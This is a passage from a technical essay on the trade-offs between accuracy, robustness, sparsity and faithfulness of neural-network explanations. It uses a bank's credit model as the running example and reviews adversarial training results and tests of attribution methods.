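$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac1F\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert_2\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert_2}$$

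In the earlier example with A1 and A2, this is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. Measuring consistency doesn't affect reconstruction, but choosing an SAE for its consistency can make reconstruction worse. In the GPT-2 experiments, reducing $k$ from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62% but lowered explained variance by four points.

Two runs can have a low score even when both recover the true features well. On synthetic data with 80 true features, the best-matching features in SAEs with 160 features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Each SAE had more features than it needed, and the extra ones differed between runs.

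## What sparsity and stability cost in accuracy

Apart from sparse autoencoders, most of the methods described so far change the bank's network, and many lower its accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy has to fall. Most of the dispute concerns adversarial training.

### An example where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Here $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. For the bank, the strong feature might be whether an applicant has defaulted before, and the weak ones might be 10,000 individual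 card payments.

The sign of a single weak feature predicts the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, on the side of zero, so its sign predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy.

Suppose an attack can shift every feature by 0.06. This shift is tiny compared with the spread of each weak feature, but it moves the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so the shift can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

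No classifier can combine the two advantages, because disagreements between the strong feature and the weak average look the same to it with or without an attack. Without an attack, the two disagree almost only for the applicants whose strong feature is wrong, about 5% of the total. Under attack, the weak average is wrong for nearly everyone, so they disagree for the 95% whose strong feature is right. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a share $q$ of disagreements, its accuracy is about $1 - 0.05q$ without an attack and $0.95q$ under attack. With $q = 0.2$, that is 99% and 19%. With $q = 0.8$, it is 96% and 76%.

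Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that any classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under this attack, however much training data it had. They also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier sets the weights of all the weak features to zero. Discarding this real evidence makes the explanation sparse. The classifier's gradient has one nonzero entry out of 10,001, so its Gini index is almost 1, while the index for the classifier that averages the weak features is almost 0.

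*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because the shift changes which label the evidence supports. Among unattacked applicants with a strong feature of 1 and a weak average of −0.03, the label −1 is about 3.5 million times as likely as the label 1, so it is sensible for a classifier to change its answer. This makes the example weaker as an argument about security but more worrying as one about explanations, because it means that adversarial training can teach a network to ignore changes that matter.

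### When simplicity is free

Semenova, Rudin and others argue, by contrast, that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, and that choosing that model barely reduces accuracy.

Suppose the bank's best model is linear, and a simple model is a scorecard with whole-number weights. Rounding the best model's weights changes each by at most 0.5. If the bank can move all the weights by up to that amount in any direction without leaving the Rashomon set, the rounded scorecard is accurate enough. The same reasoning works for any kind of simple model, as long as one always lies close enough to the best model. The two records of income are an extreme case, since a network can drop one of them without losing accuracy. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues also describes a choice that doesn't reduce accuracy, because it concerns which of several equally accurate classifiers training selects.

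In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that combines the strong feature with 4,000 of the weak ones, in the best proportions, is still 99.0% accurate. So the bank can drop 6,000 features and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy, but an explanation with 4,001 features is still long. Dropping the other 4,000 weak features lowers accuracy by another four points.

A bank can find out which of the two situations applies to its data by training both kinds of model. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) did this for a model that combines many small rules. Raising the noise level in training simplified the model's explanations and made the model more robust but less accurate.

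### Is the loss necessary on real data?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least for images. They measured how far apart images from different classes are. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel. A typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031, so even moving both images towards each other brings them only 0.062 closer, and they never meet. Classes were also far enough apart in MNIST, and in SVHN and a subset of ImageNet after the team removed a few duplicates and noisy images.

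Yang and colleagues then prove that if two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands any perturbation smaller than $r$. It uses the function

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^+)}{2r}$$

where each distance is to the nearest possible member of a class. For a member of the positive class, the first distance is at least $2r$ and the second is 0, so $f$ is at least 1. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so $f$ stays positive.

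The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Two applicants drawn at random from the example of Tsipras and colleagues almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, while the attack can bring them only 0.12 closer. A sample from that example would therefore easily pass the separation test, even though the example provably involves a loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that the example's classes overlap because bell curves extend indefinitely, but a finite sample doesn't reveal such an overlap. They acknowledge that they measured only the available images, while their theorem concerns all possible ones. The theorem also doesn't show how to train the classifier or whether its explanations would be good.

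In their experiments, robust networks generalised badly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and 93.5% when those images were attacked. On new images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Adding dropout narrowed the gap. On SVHN, the best robust network with dropout reached 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for natural training. On CIFAR-10, the best reached 86.4%, more than seven points behind natural training.

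If poor generalisation is the cause, more data should help. In 2020, Raghunathan and others proposed *robust self-training*, which can also use unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues tested it with labelled images only, and it reached at most 85.1% on CIFAR-10 without dropout. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and that natural training overtook it as the training set grew. The improvement with few examples fits the earlier results on sepsis and ten-year survival, where penalties on explanations improved accuracy in networks prone to overfitting.

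Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites a proof by Javanmard and others that any robust algorithm has limited accuracy in linear settings, but also gains from unlabelled data in two-layer networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says only that the trade-off occurs for some distributions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists remedies such as adding unlabelled data and reweighting misclassified examples.

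The gap has not closed in practice either. An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but the bank can't use one unless somebody knows how to train it. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two methods designed to reduce the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, they reached only 82.1% and 82.6% accuracy on ordinary images. Using a larger budget late in training lowered the first figure to 77.6% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack by only 0.2 points.

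### Reported losses compared

The table collects results for different training methods. Accuracy is on ordinary inputs, in percent, before and after the change in training.

| Training | Dataset | Budget or penalty | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Chalasani and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | – | −0.6 |
| Adversarial (Tsipras and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.2 → 89.6 | −2.6 |
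| Adversarial (Tsipras and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.2 → 86.5 | −5.7 |
| Adversarial (Tsipras and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.2 → 79.6 | −12.6 |
| Adversarial (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.8 → 83.5 | −10.3 |
| Adversarial (Bhusal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 90.9 → 80.5 | −10.4 |
| Neural LASSO | CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 on gradient | 80.9 → 79.3 | −1.6 |
| Smoothness prior | CIFAR-10 | λ = 0.0001 | 93 → 92.5 | −0.5 |
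| Adversarial (Gong and colleagues) | ImageNette | 0.01 | 89.0 → 90.5 | +1.5 |
| Adversarial (Gong and colleagues) | ImageNette | 0.10 | 89.0 → 78.9 | −10.1 |
| Low-curvature network | SVHN | gradient penalty | 96.0 → 96.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-explaining network | MNIST | strongest stability penalty | 99.1 → 98.7 | −0.4 |
| Flip-consistent attributions | ImageNet, 100 classes | left-right flips | 93.6 → 93.3 | −0.3 |
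| R2ET | ImageNet | gap and curvature terms | 81.4 → 77.2 | −4.2 |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by anywhere from under one percentage point to more than twelve, mainly because the perturbation budgets differ. When Tsipras and colleagues changed only the budget, each doubling of it roughly doubled the drop in accuracy.

Chalasani and colleagues list their attack budget as 1.0, which almost certainly means one grey level out of 255. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead, an attack with that budget could turn any image into any other, and no network could learn from the result.

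Bhusal and colleagues list a budget of 0.1, which should be about 25 grey levels because their algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Yet their network lost no more accuracy than other networks did with a budget of 8 grey levels, and it classified 54% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% to 44% for those networks. A larger budget should have made both figures worse. The code may have applied the attack after standardising the pixels, a common step that divides them by a standard deviation of about 0.25, which would make the budget only about 6 grey levels. A weaker attack at test time could also explain the high accuracy under attack.

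The measured accuracy loss also depends on the baseline. The Neural LASSO's loss is small, but it is relative to a weak network. R2ET's loss grows to 5.0 points when the baseline is a network fine-tuned without a penalty.

A bank that wants sparse explanations may not need a budget of 8/255. Lunk and colleagues found clearly sparser gradients at budgets that hardly affected accuracy. Another compromise is to mix ordinary and attacked images in each batch. In tests by Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, this recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of accuracy lost on ordinary images but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points. They didn't measure its effect on sparsity.

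### Who bears the loss

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, relying on the strong feature alone lowers overall accuracy by about five points. But accuracy falls from 99.9% to zero for the 5% of applicants whose strong feature is misleading, and rises slightly to 100% for everyone else. At the bank, that 5% might be people who defaulted once, years ago, and whose card payments since then show that they are reliable. The network would refuse them all, and each would get a short, stable explanation that mentions only the default.

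Some evidence suggests that real networks lose accuracy unevenly. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes one study that found differences between classes in the accuracy and robustness of adversarially trained models, and another that found severe disparities between groups of data. Giving the disadvantaged classes more weight in the training loss lowered overall performance. Most papers on training for better explanations report only average accuracy, so the bank would have to check accuracy for its own groups of applicants.

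### The cost in computation

Each step in the search for a perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 steps on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNette, so each update took about 41 and 21 times as much computation, respectively, as in natural training. Most of the other methods only double or triple the training time. Weight-sparse Transformers are the exception and need at least 100 times as much computation as comparable dense models, in training and in use.

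The other methods mostly add computation only during training, whereas repairing explanations afterwards adds computation to every explanation. If the bank trains on 50,000 examples for 100 epochs, adversarial training with a 40-step search adds 200 million gradient calculations. SmoothGrad with 50 samples needs 49 more gradients per explanation than the plain gradient. Adversarial training therefore needs less computation in total only after about four million explanations, or about 100,000 with a single-step search.

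For a linear model, there may be a simpler way to get the same result. Tsipras and colleagues used natural training to build a classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens, but gave it only the few pixels most strongly correlated with the label. It was more robust than an adversarially trained classifier. Chalasani and colleagues object that selecting features in advance is cumbersome, because the data must be prepared again for each new threshold, and that it is awkward for categorical features when only some of the categories are irrelevant. Neither objection seems serious for a bank whose model has four features, but in a deep network for photographs, a pixel that is only weakly correlated with the label may be essential in combination with others.

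## What the explanation still says about the model

The bank might accept some loss of accuracy if applicants learned more from the new explanations about why it refused them. But training can make an attribution sparser or more stable without changing what the network relies on. Heo and others showed in 2019 that training can alter a network's explanations with little change in accuracy. The Gini index and the stability measures can't detect this, because they depend only on the attributions.

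### Identical predictions with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the logit gradients used as attributions can change arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. Softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. This number can be any differentiable function $s(x)$ of the input. Adding it changes the gradient of every logit by $\nabla s(x)$, which can point in any direction.

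Suppose $x_1$ is how far an applicant's debt exceeds a typical level, and $x_2$ is their time at the current address. Two networks calculate these logits:

| Network | Logit for refusal | Logit for approval | Gradient of refusal logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3x_1$ | $0$ | (3, 0) |
| B | $5x_2$ | $5x_2 - 3x_1$ | (0, 5) |

The refusal logit exceeds the approval logit by $3x_1$ in both networks, so they give every applicant the same probabilities. At $x = (1, 1)$, the probability of refusal is 95% in both. Network B's gradient is as sparse as two features allow and is the same for every applicant, so no perturbation can change it. Yet its only nonzero entry is for time at the current address, which does not affect the decision. Integrated gradients of the refusal logit, with a baseline of (0, 0), also assign all the attribution to debt in network A and to time at the current address in network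 B.

A removal test can even confirm the wrong explanation. At $x = (1,1)$, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers network B's refusal logit from 5 to 0, which matches its gradient. The infidelity is zero for this change and every other. If the test measures the probability of refusal instead, setting $x_2$ to zero has no effect, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the probability from 95% to 50%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend using probabilities or accuracy, not logits, in removal tests.

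The shift $s(x)$ cancels out in the probabilities, the cross-entropy loss and the difference between two logits. The gradient of the difference is (3, 0) for both networks. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point about probabilities. However, the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is confident. In the example, it is 0.14 for debt at $x_1 = 1$ and 0.0004 at $x_1 = 3$. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, but with more than two classes, someone has to choose which class to compare against.

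Srinivas and Fleuret point out another weakness of the loss gradient. Adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each entry of its gradient by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and each gradient entry by up to 10. Methods that lower curvature are effective against such a ripple, because its second derivative reaches 100,000, but not against the shift in network B, which has no curvature.

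Integrated gradients attributions depend on the baseline as well as the model's output. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST classifiers that make identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A baseline of zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so their attributions differ. The attributions agree when both networks use a black baseline.

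### What training does about the shift

Adversarial training can't distinguish network A from network B, because their losses are the same at every input, attacked or not. If the bank then explains decisions with the gradient of a logit, it is using a gradient that the training only partly constrained.

A penalty on logit gradients does constrain the shift, but the network can satisfy it by changing only the shift. Suppose network C has a refusal logit of $\min(0, 3x_1)$ and an approval logit of $\min(0, -3x_1)$. The difference is still $3x_1$, so every probability is the same as before, but the higher logit is now always zero. Its gradient is zero for every applicant except those exactly at $x_1 = 0$, so a penalty on the predicted class's logit gradient is also zero for those applicants, even though the network still refuses people for their debt exactly as network A does.

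Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look at all sensible because the logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had a penalty that makes the logits a better model of the images, one had the opposite penalty, and one had a penalty on the size of the gradient. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, 74.9% and 76.6% respectively. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy dropped.

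The most interesting comparison used the gradients of all four networks to explain the ordinary one. Gradients from the network with the better image model and from the gradient-penalised network identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. A cleaner map may therefore reflect what the pictures contain more than how a particular network classifies them. But the test removed only the least important pixels, and two networks could both ignore the background while relying on different parts of the object.

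### Does stability make an explanation faithful?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports an empirical link between robustness and faithfulness, but cautions that its faithfulness measures may not be comprehensive.

Stability isn't enough, though, because a method that gives every applicant the same attribution is perfectly stable. Identical attributions can be faithful to a linear function, such as the difference between network A's logits, but not to a deep network that rejects one applicant because of debt and another because of income.

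Yeh and colleagues prove a link in the other direction. If an explanation changes much more than the network does, it must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. Let $S_A$ be the largest average change in the attribution's prediction $I^\top A$ when the input moves by at most $r$. Let $S_f$ and $S_f'$ be the largest average changes in the network's output at the original input and at the input after removing $I$. When $S_A$ is greater than $S_f + S_f'$,

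$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le r}\mathrm{infidelity}(x+u)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{S_A-S_f-S_f'}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose removing an applicant's debt lowers the refusal score by 1. For a nearly identical applicant, the scores with and without the debt each differ by at most 0.1 from the first applicant's, so the drop is between 0.8 and 1.2. If the attribution predicts drops that are 2 apart for the two applicants, at least one prediction must be off by at least 0.9, because the actual drops differ by at most 0.2. Infidelity is the squared error here, so the worst infidelity is at least 0.81.

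The theorem doesn't identify which applicant has the wrong explanation. It also guarantees nothing about stable explanations, since $S_A$ is zero for a constant explanation. If the network's output changes abruptly, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly too.

### Smoothing and its price

Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing can make an explanation more faithful if the errors of neighbouring explanations largely cancel out and the network responds similarly across the neighbourhood. They illustrate this with a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, that rises like a staircase. At $(20, 11.9)$ its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ seems irrelevant. But raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the value to 18. Averaging the gradient over a large region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

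On MNIST, applying SmoothGrad to the gradient reduced its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. With wider smoothing, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity reached a minimum and then gradually rose.

Tan and Tian argued in 2023 that a robust model automatically gives robust explanations, whereas smoothing can make explanations less faithful. This claim about smoothing and the seemingly contradictory one by Yeh and colleagues can both be true, because faithfulness depends on the size of the change being predicted. If $b$ rises by only 0.05 in the staircase example, the output stays at 16. The plain gradient predicts this correctly, while the smoothed one predicts an increase of 0.025. Yeh and colleagues also show that as changes to single features shrink to zero, the plain gradient becomes the explanation with the lowest infidelity, so smoothing can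 only increase infidelity in that limit.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found a similar split in experiments. Its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but raised it significantly on measures designed to allow for noise. A bank has some reason to smooth its explanations if it wants to tell applicants how a substantial change would affect the decision, but not if it is checking for sensitivity to tiny changes.

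The claim about robust models has some theoretical support. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites work that identifies Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change, as the link between stable predictions and stable attributions. But "for free" is too strong as a general rule. In Singh and colleagues' tests, adversarial training on SVHN made attributions less stable under attack, and robust networks are often less accurate.

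Retraining can also improve faithfulness by reducing the network's curvature, which makes the network behave more like its explanation. If the network had no curvature, its gradient would predict the effect of every change to the input exactly. In general, the error is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of the change. With a largest curvature of 0.2 and a change of length 1, the error is at most 0.1 and the infidelity at most 0.01.

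Yeh and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary MNIST network with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. The table shows infidelity, and "Optimal" is the explanation constructed to minimise it.

| Explanation | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| IG | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Optimal | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Every explanation, including the optimal one, improved by a factor of roughly seven to nine. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the network's output changing less, rather than from better attributions. If removing pixels changes the output a third as much, the squared error falls to a ninth even when each feature's share of the attribution stays the same. The gradient was about five times as unfaithful as the optimal explanation in the ordinary network and six times as unfaithful in the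 robust one.

### Training explanations to highlight the right evidence

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) asked more directly whether training on explanations changes what a network relies on. They studied *explanation-guided learning*, which uses human annotations of the relevant evidence during training. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added a *shortcut*, a cue that often matches the correct label but has nothing to do with the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, it matched the label in 95% of training images.

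They compared two ways of using the outline of the clothing. One penalises the network when its gradient highlights pixels outside the outline or fails to match it, much as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did with irrelevant features in 2017. The other trains the network on additional images. The most successful version, called Sufficiency, uses images in which everything except the clothing is replaced by the average colour.

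The attribution penalties improved *plausibility*, the agreement between explanations and what people expect. They raised the share of the attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the label, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 for the additional images. The penalties' accuracy gains may also be slightly inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues report choosing the strength of each penalty by the model's accuracy on the same test images.

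The networks were also tested on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training for sufficiency most reliably shifted the networks towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matched background. Tints were harder to counter because isolating the clothing doesn't remove them. The attribution penalties had weaker and less consistent effects on these tests, so much of what they changed was the displayed explanation rather than what the networks relied on.

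Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by combining deletion with the reverse test, which removes the lowest-scored pixels first and should leave the prediction unchanged for longer. They gave early removals the most weight. The faithfulness scores didn't consistently rise and fall with either plausibility or resistance to shortcuts. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explainers.

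With the coloured square, combining all the methods improved accuracy, plausibility and reliance on the clothing, but lowered faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the network did. Before the training, an explanation that highlighted the square could be highly faithful, because the network relied on the square. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't mean the network uses the right evidence.

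The shift described by Srinivas and Fleuret may also have contributed. Several of the explanation methods were applied to the predicted class's logit, while the removal test checked whether the predicted class changed. A training method that shifted all the logits for an input equally could have changed those explanations without affecting the predictions. The experiments don't separate this effect from the others.

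### Are robust networks more explainable?

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, compared an ordinary ResNet18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions instead of single numbers. None of the three was adversarially trained. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 84%, 70% and 68%, respectively.

The usual removal tests gave contradictory results. For the ordinary network, integrated gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, while the reverse was true of Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps. Nielsen and colleagues blame this contradiction on the artificial images both tests create. They propose adding a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image, step by step. The faster accuracy falls, the more faithful they consider the map.

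By this measure, no type of network was the most explainable across all six attribution methods and four datasets, three of which were medical. The Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient, which was one of the two most successful methods. But moving an image along its gradient is close to an adversarial attack, so the test almost inherently favours gradients.

The comparison between networks has a similar problem. Nielsen and colleagues divide the accuracy after adding the map by the accuracy after adding random noise. Suppose two networks both fall to 40% accuracy with the map added, but with noise one falls to 50% and the other, which was trained on noise, falls only to 80%. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.5. Lower is better, so the noise-trained network seems to have more faithful explanations, but the difference comes entirely from its resistance to noise.

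### Why removal scores don't transfer between networks

Removal tests have the same weakness when training has prepared only one of the networks for missing features. Saliency-guided training replaces unimportant pixels with random values, and Sufficiency replaces the background with the average colour. Dembinsky and colleagues filled removed pixels with that colour in their main faithfulness test, so the altered images were more like the training images of some networks than those of others. They got similar results when they added noise instead, so the fill colour is less likely to explain their findings.

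It helps to compare each network's drop in output with its drop after random removal. Suppose removing the highest-scored tenth of the pixels lowers an ordinary network's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing a random tenth lowers it to 0.4. For a network trained with missing pixels, the same two removals lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.85. The ordinary network has the larger total drop, but removing its highest-scored pixels lowers the probability by only 0.1 more than random removal does, compared with 0.25 for the other network. Even this comparison isn't completely fair, since random removal scatters the missing pixels, while removing the pixels that a good attribution scores highest may remove a whole object.

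Srinivas and Fleuret used one fixed network for all the tests, which avoids differences in how networks handle missing pixels. But this measures how well one network's attributions explain another network, which is not what an applicant needs to know.

### Checks with a known answer

Researchers can plant a feature and compare the explanation with it. The bank could add to its training records a meaningless code that matches refusal in 95% of cases. It would train one network normally and another with an attribution penalty, then swap the code on new applications.

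Suppose the code receives 60% of the attribution in the ordinary network, and swapping it for the other code reverses 40% of decisions. In the penalised network, the code receives only 5%. If the swap reverses 3% of that network's decisions, the training has changed what the network relies on. If it still reverses 38%, the training has mainly changed the explanation. Both codes occur in the training data, so the swap doesn't give either network an unfamiliar kind of input.

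The check should also include an explainer that was not used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the plain gradient, and the improvement in plausibility carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but only weakly to SHAP and other explainers that alter the input and measure the output. Agreement among gradient methods is therefore poor evidence that the network itself has changed.

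Planted features can also test whether an explanation is useful to people. Yeh and colleagues placed a picture of a bird or frog beside a caption and trained one network to rely on the picture and another on the caption. Each network was over 95% accurate overall but no better than chance when given only the part it didn't rely on. Sixteen people then tried to work out from the attribution maps whether each network used the picture or the caption. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, where guessing would give 50%.

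They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity. That explanation had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues constructed it by removing exactly the left or right half of the image. But the SmoothGrad result is a reason not to judge whether a cleaner map is more informative by ratings alone, such as those of the graduate students who preferred smoothed maps.

Passing such a test shows only that the method worked for the planted feature. A code in its own field is easy to isolate, but a real shortcut may be spread over many features, like the tint in the images. The explanation can also mislead in ways that a swap won't reveal. For example, a rationale model may use a comma as a code for a bad review, or a pruned circuit may follow a different rule from the full network. The bank would need to repeat the test with several kinds of planted feature, including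 some that overlap with the information it wants the network to use.
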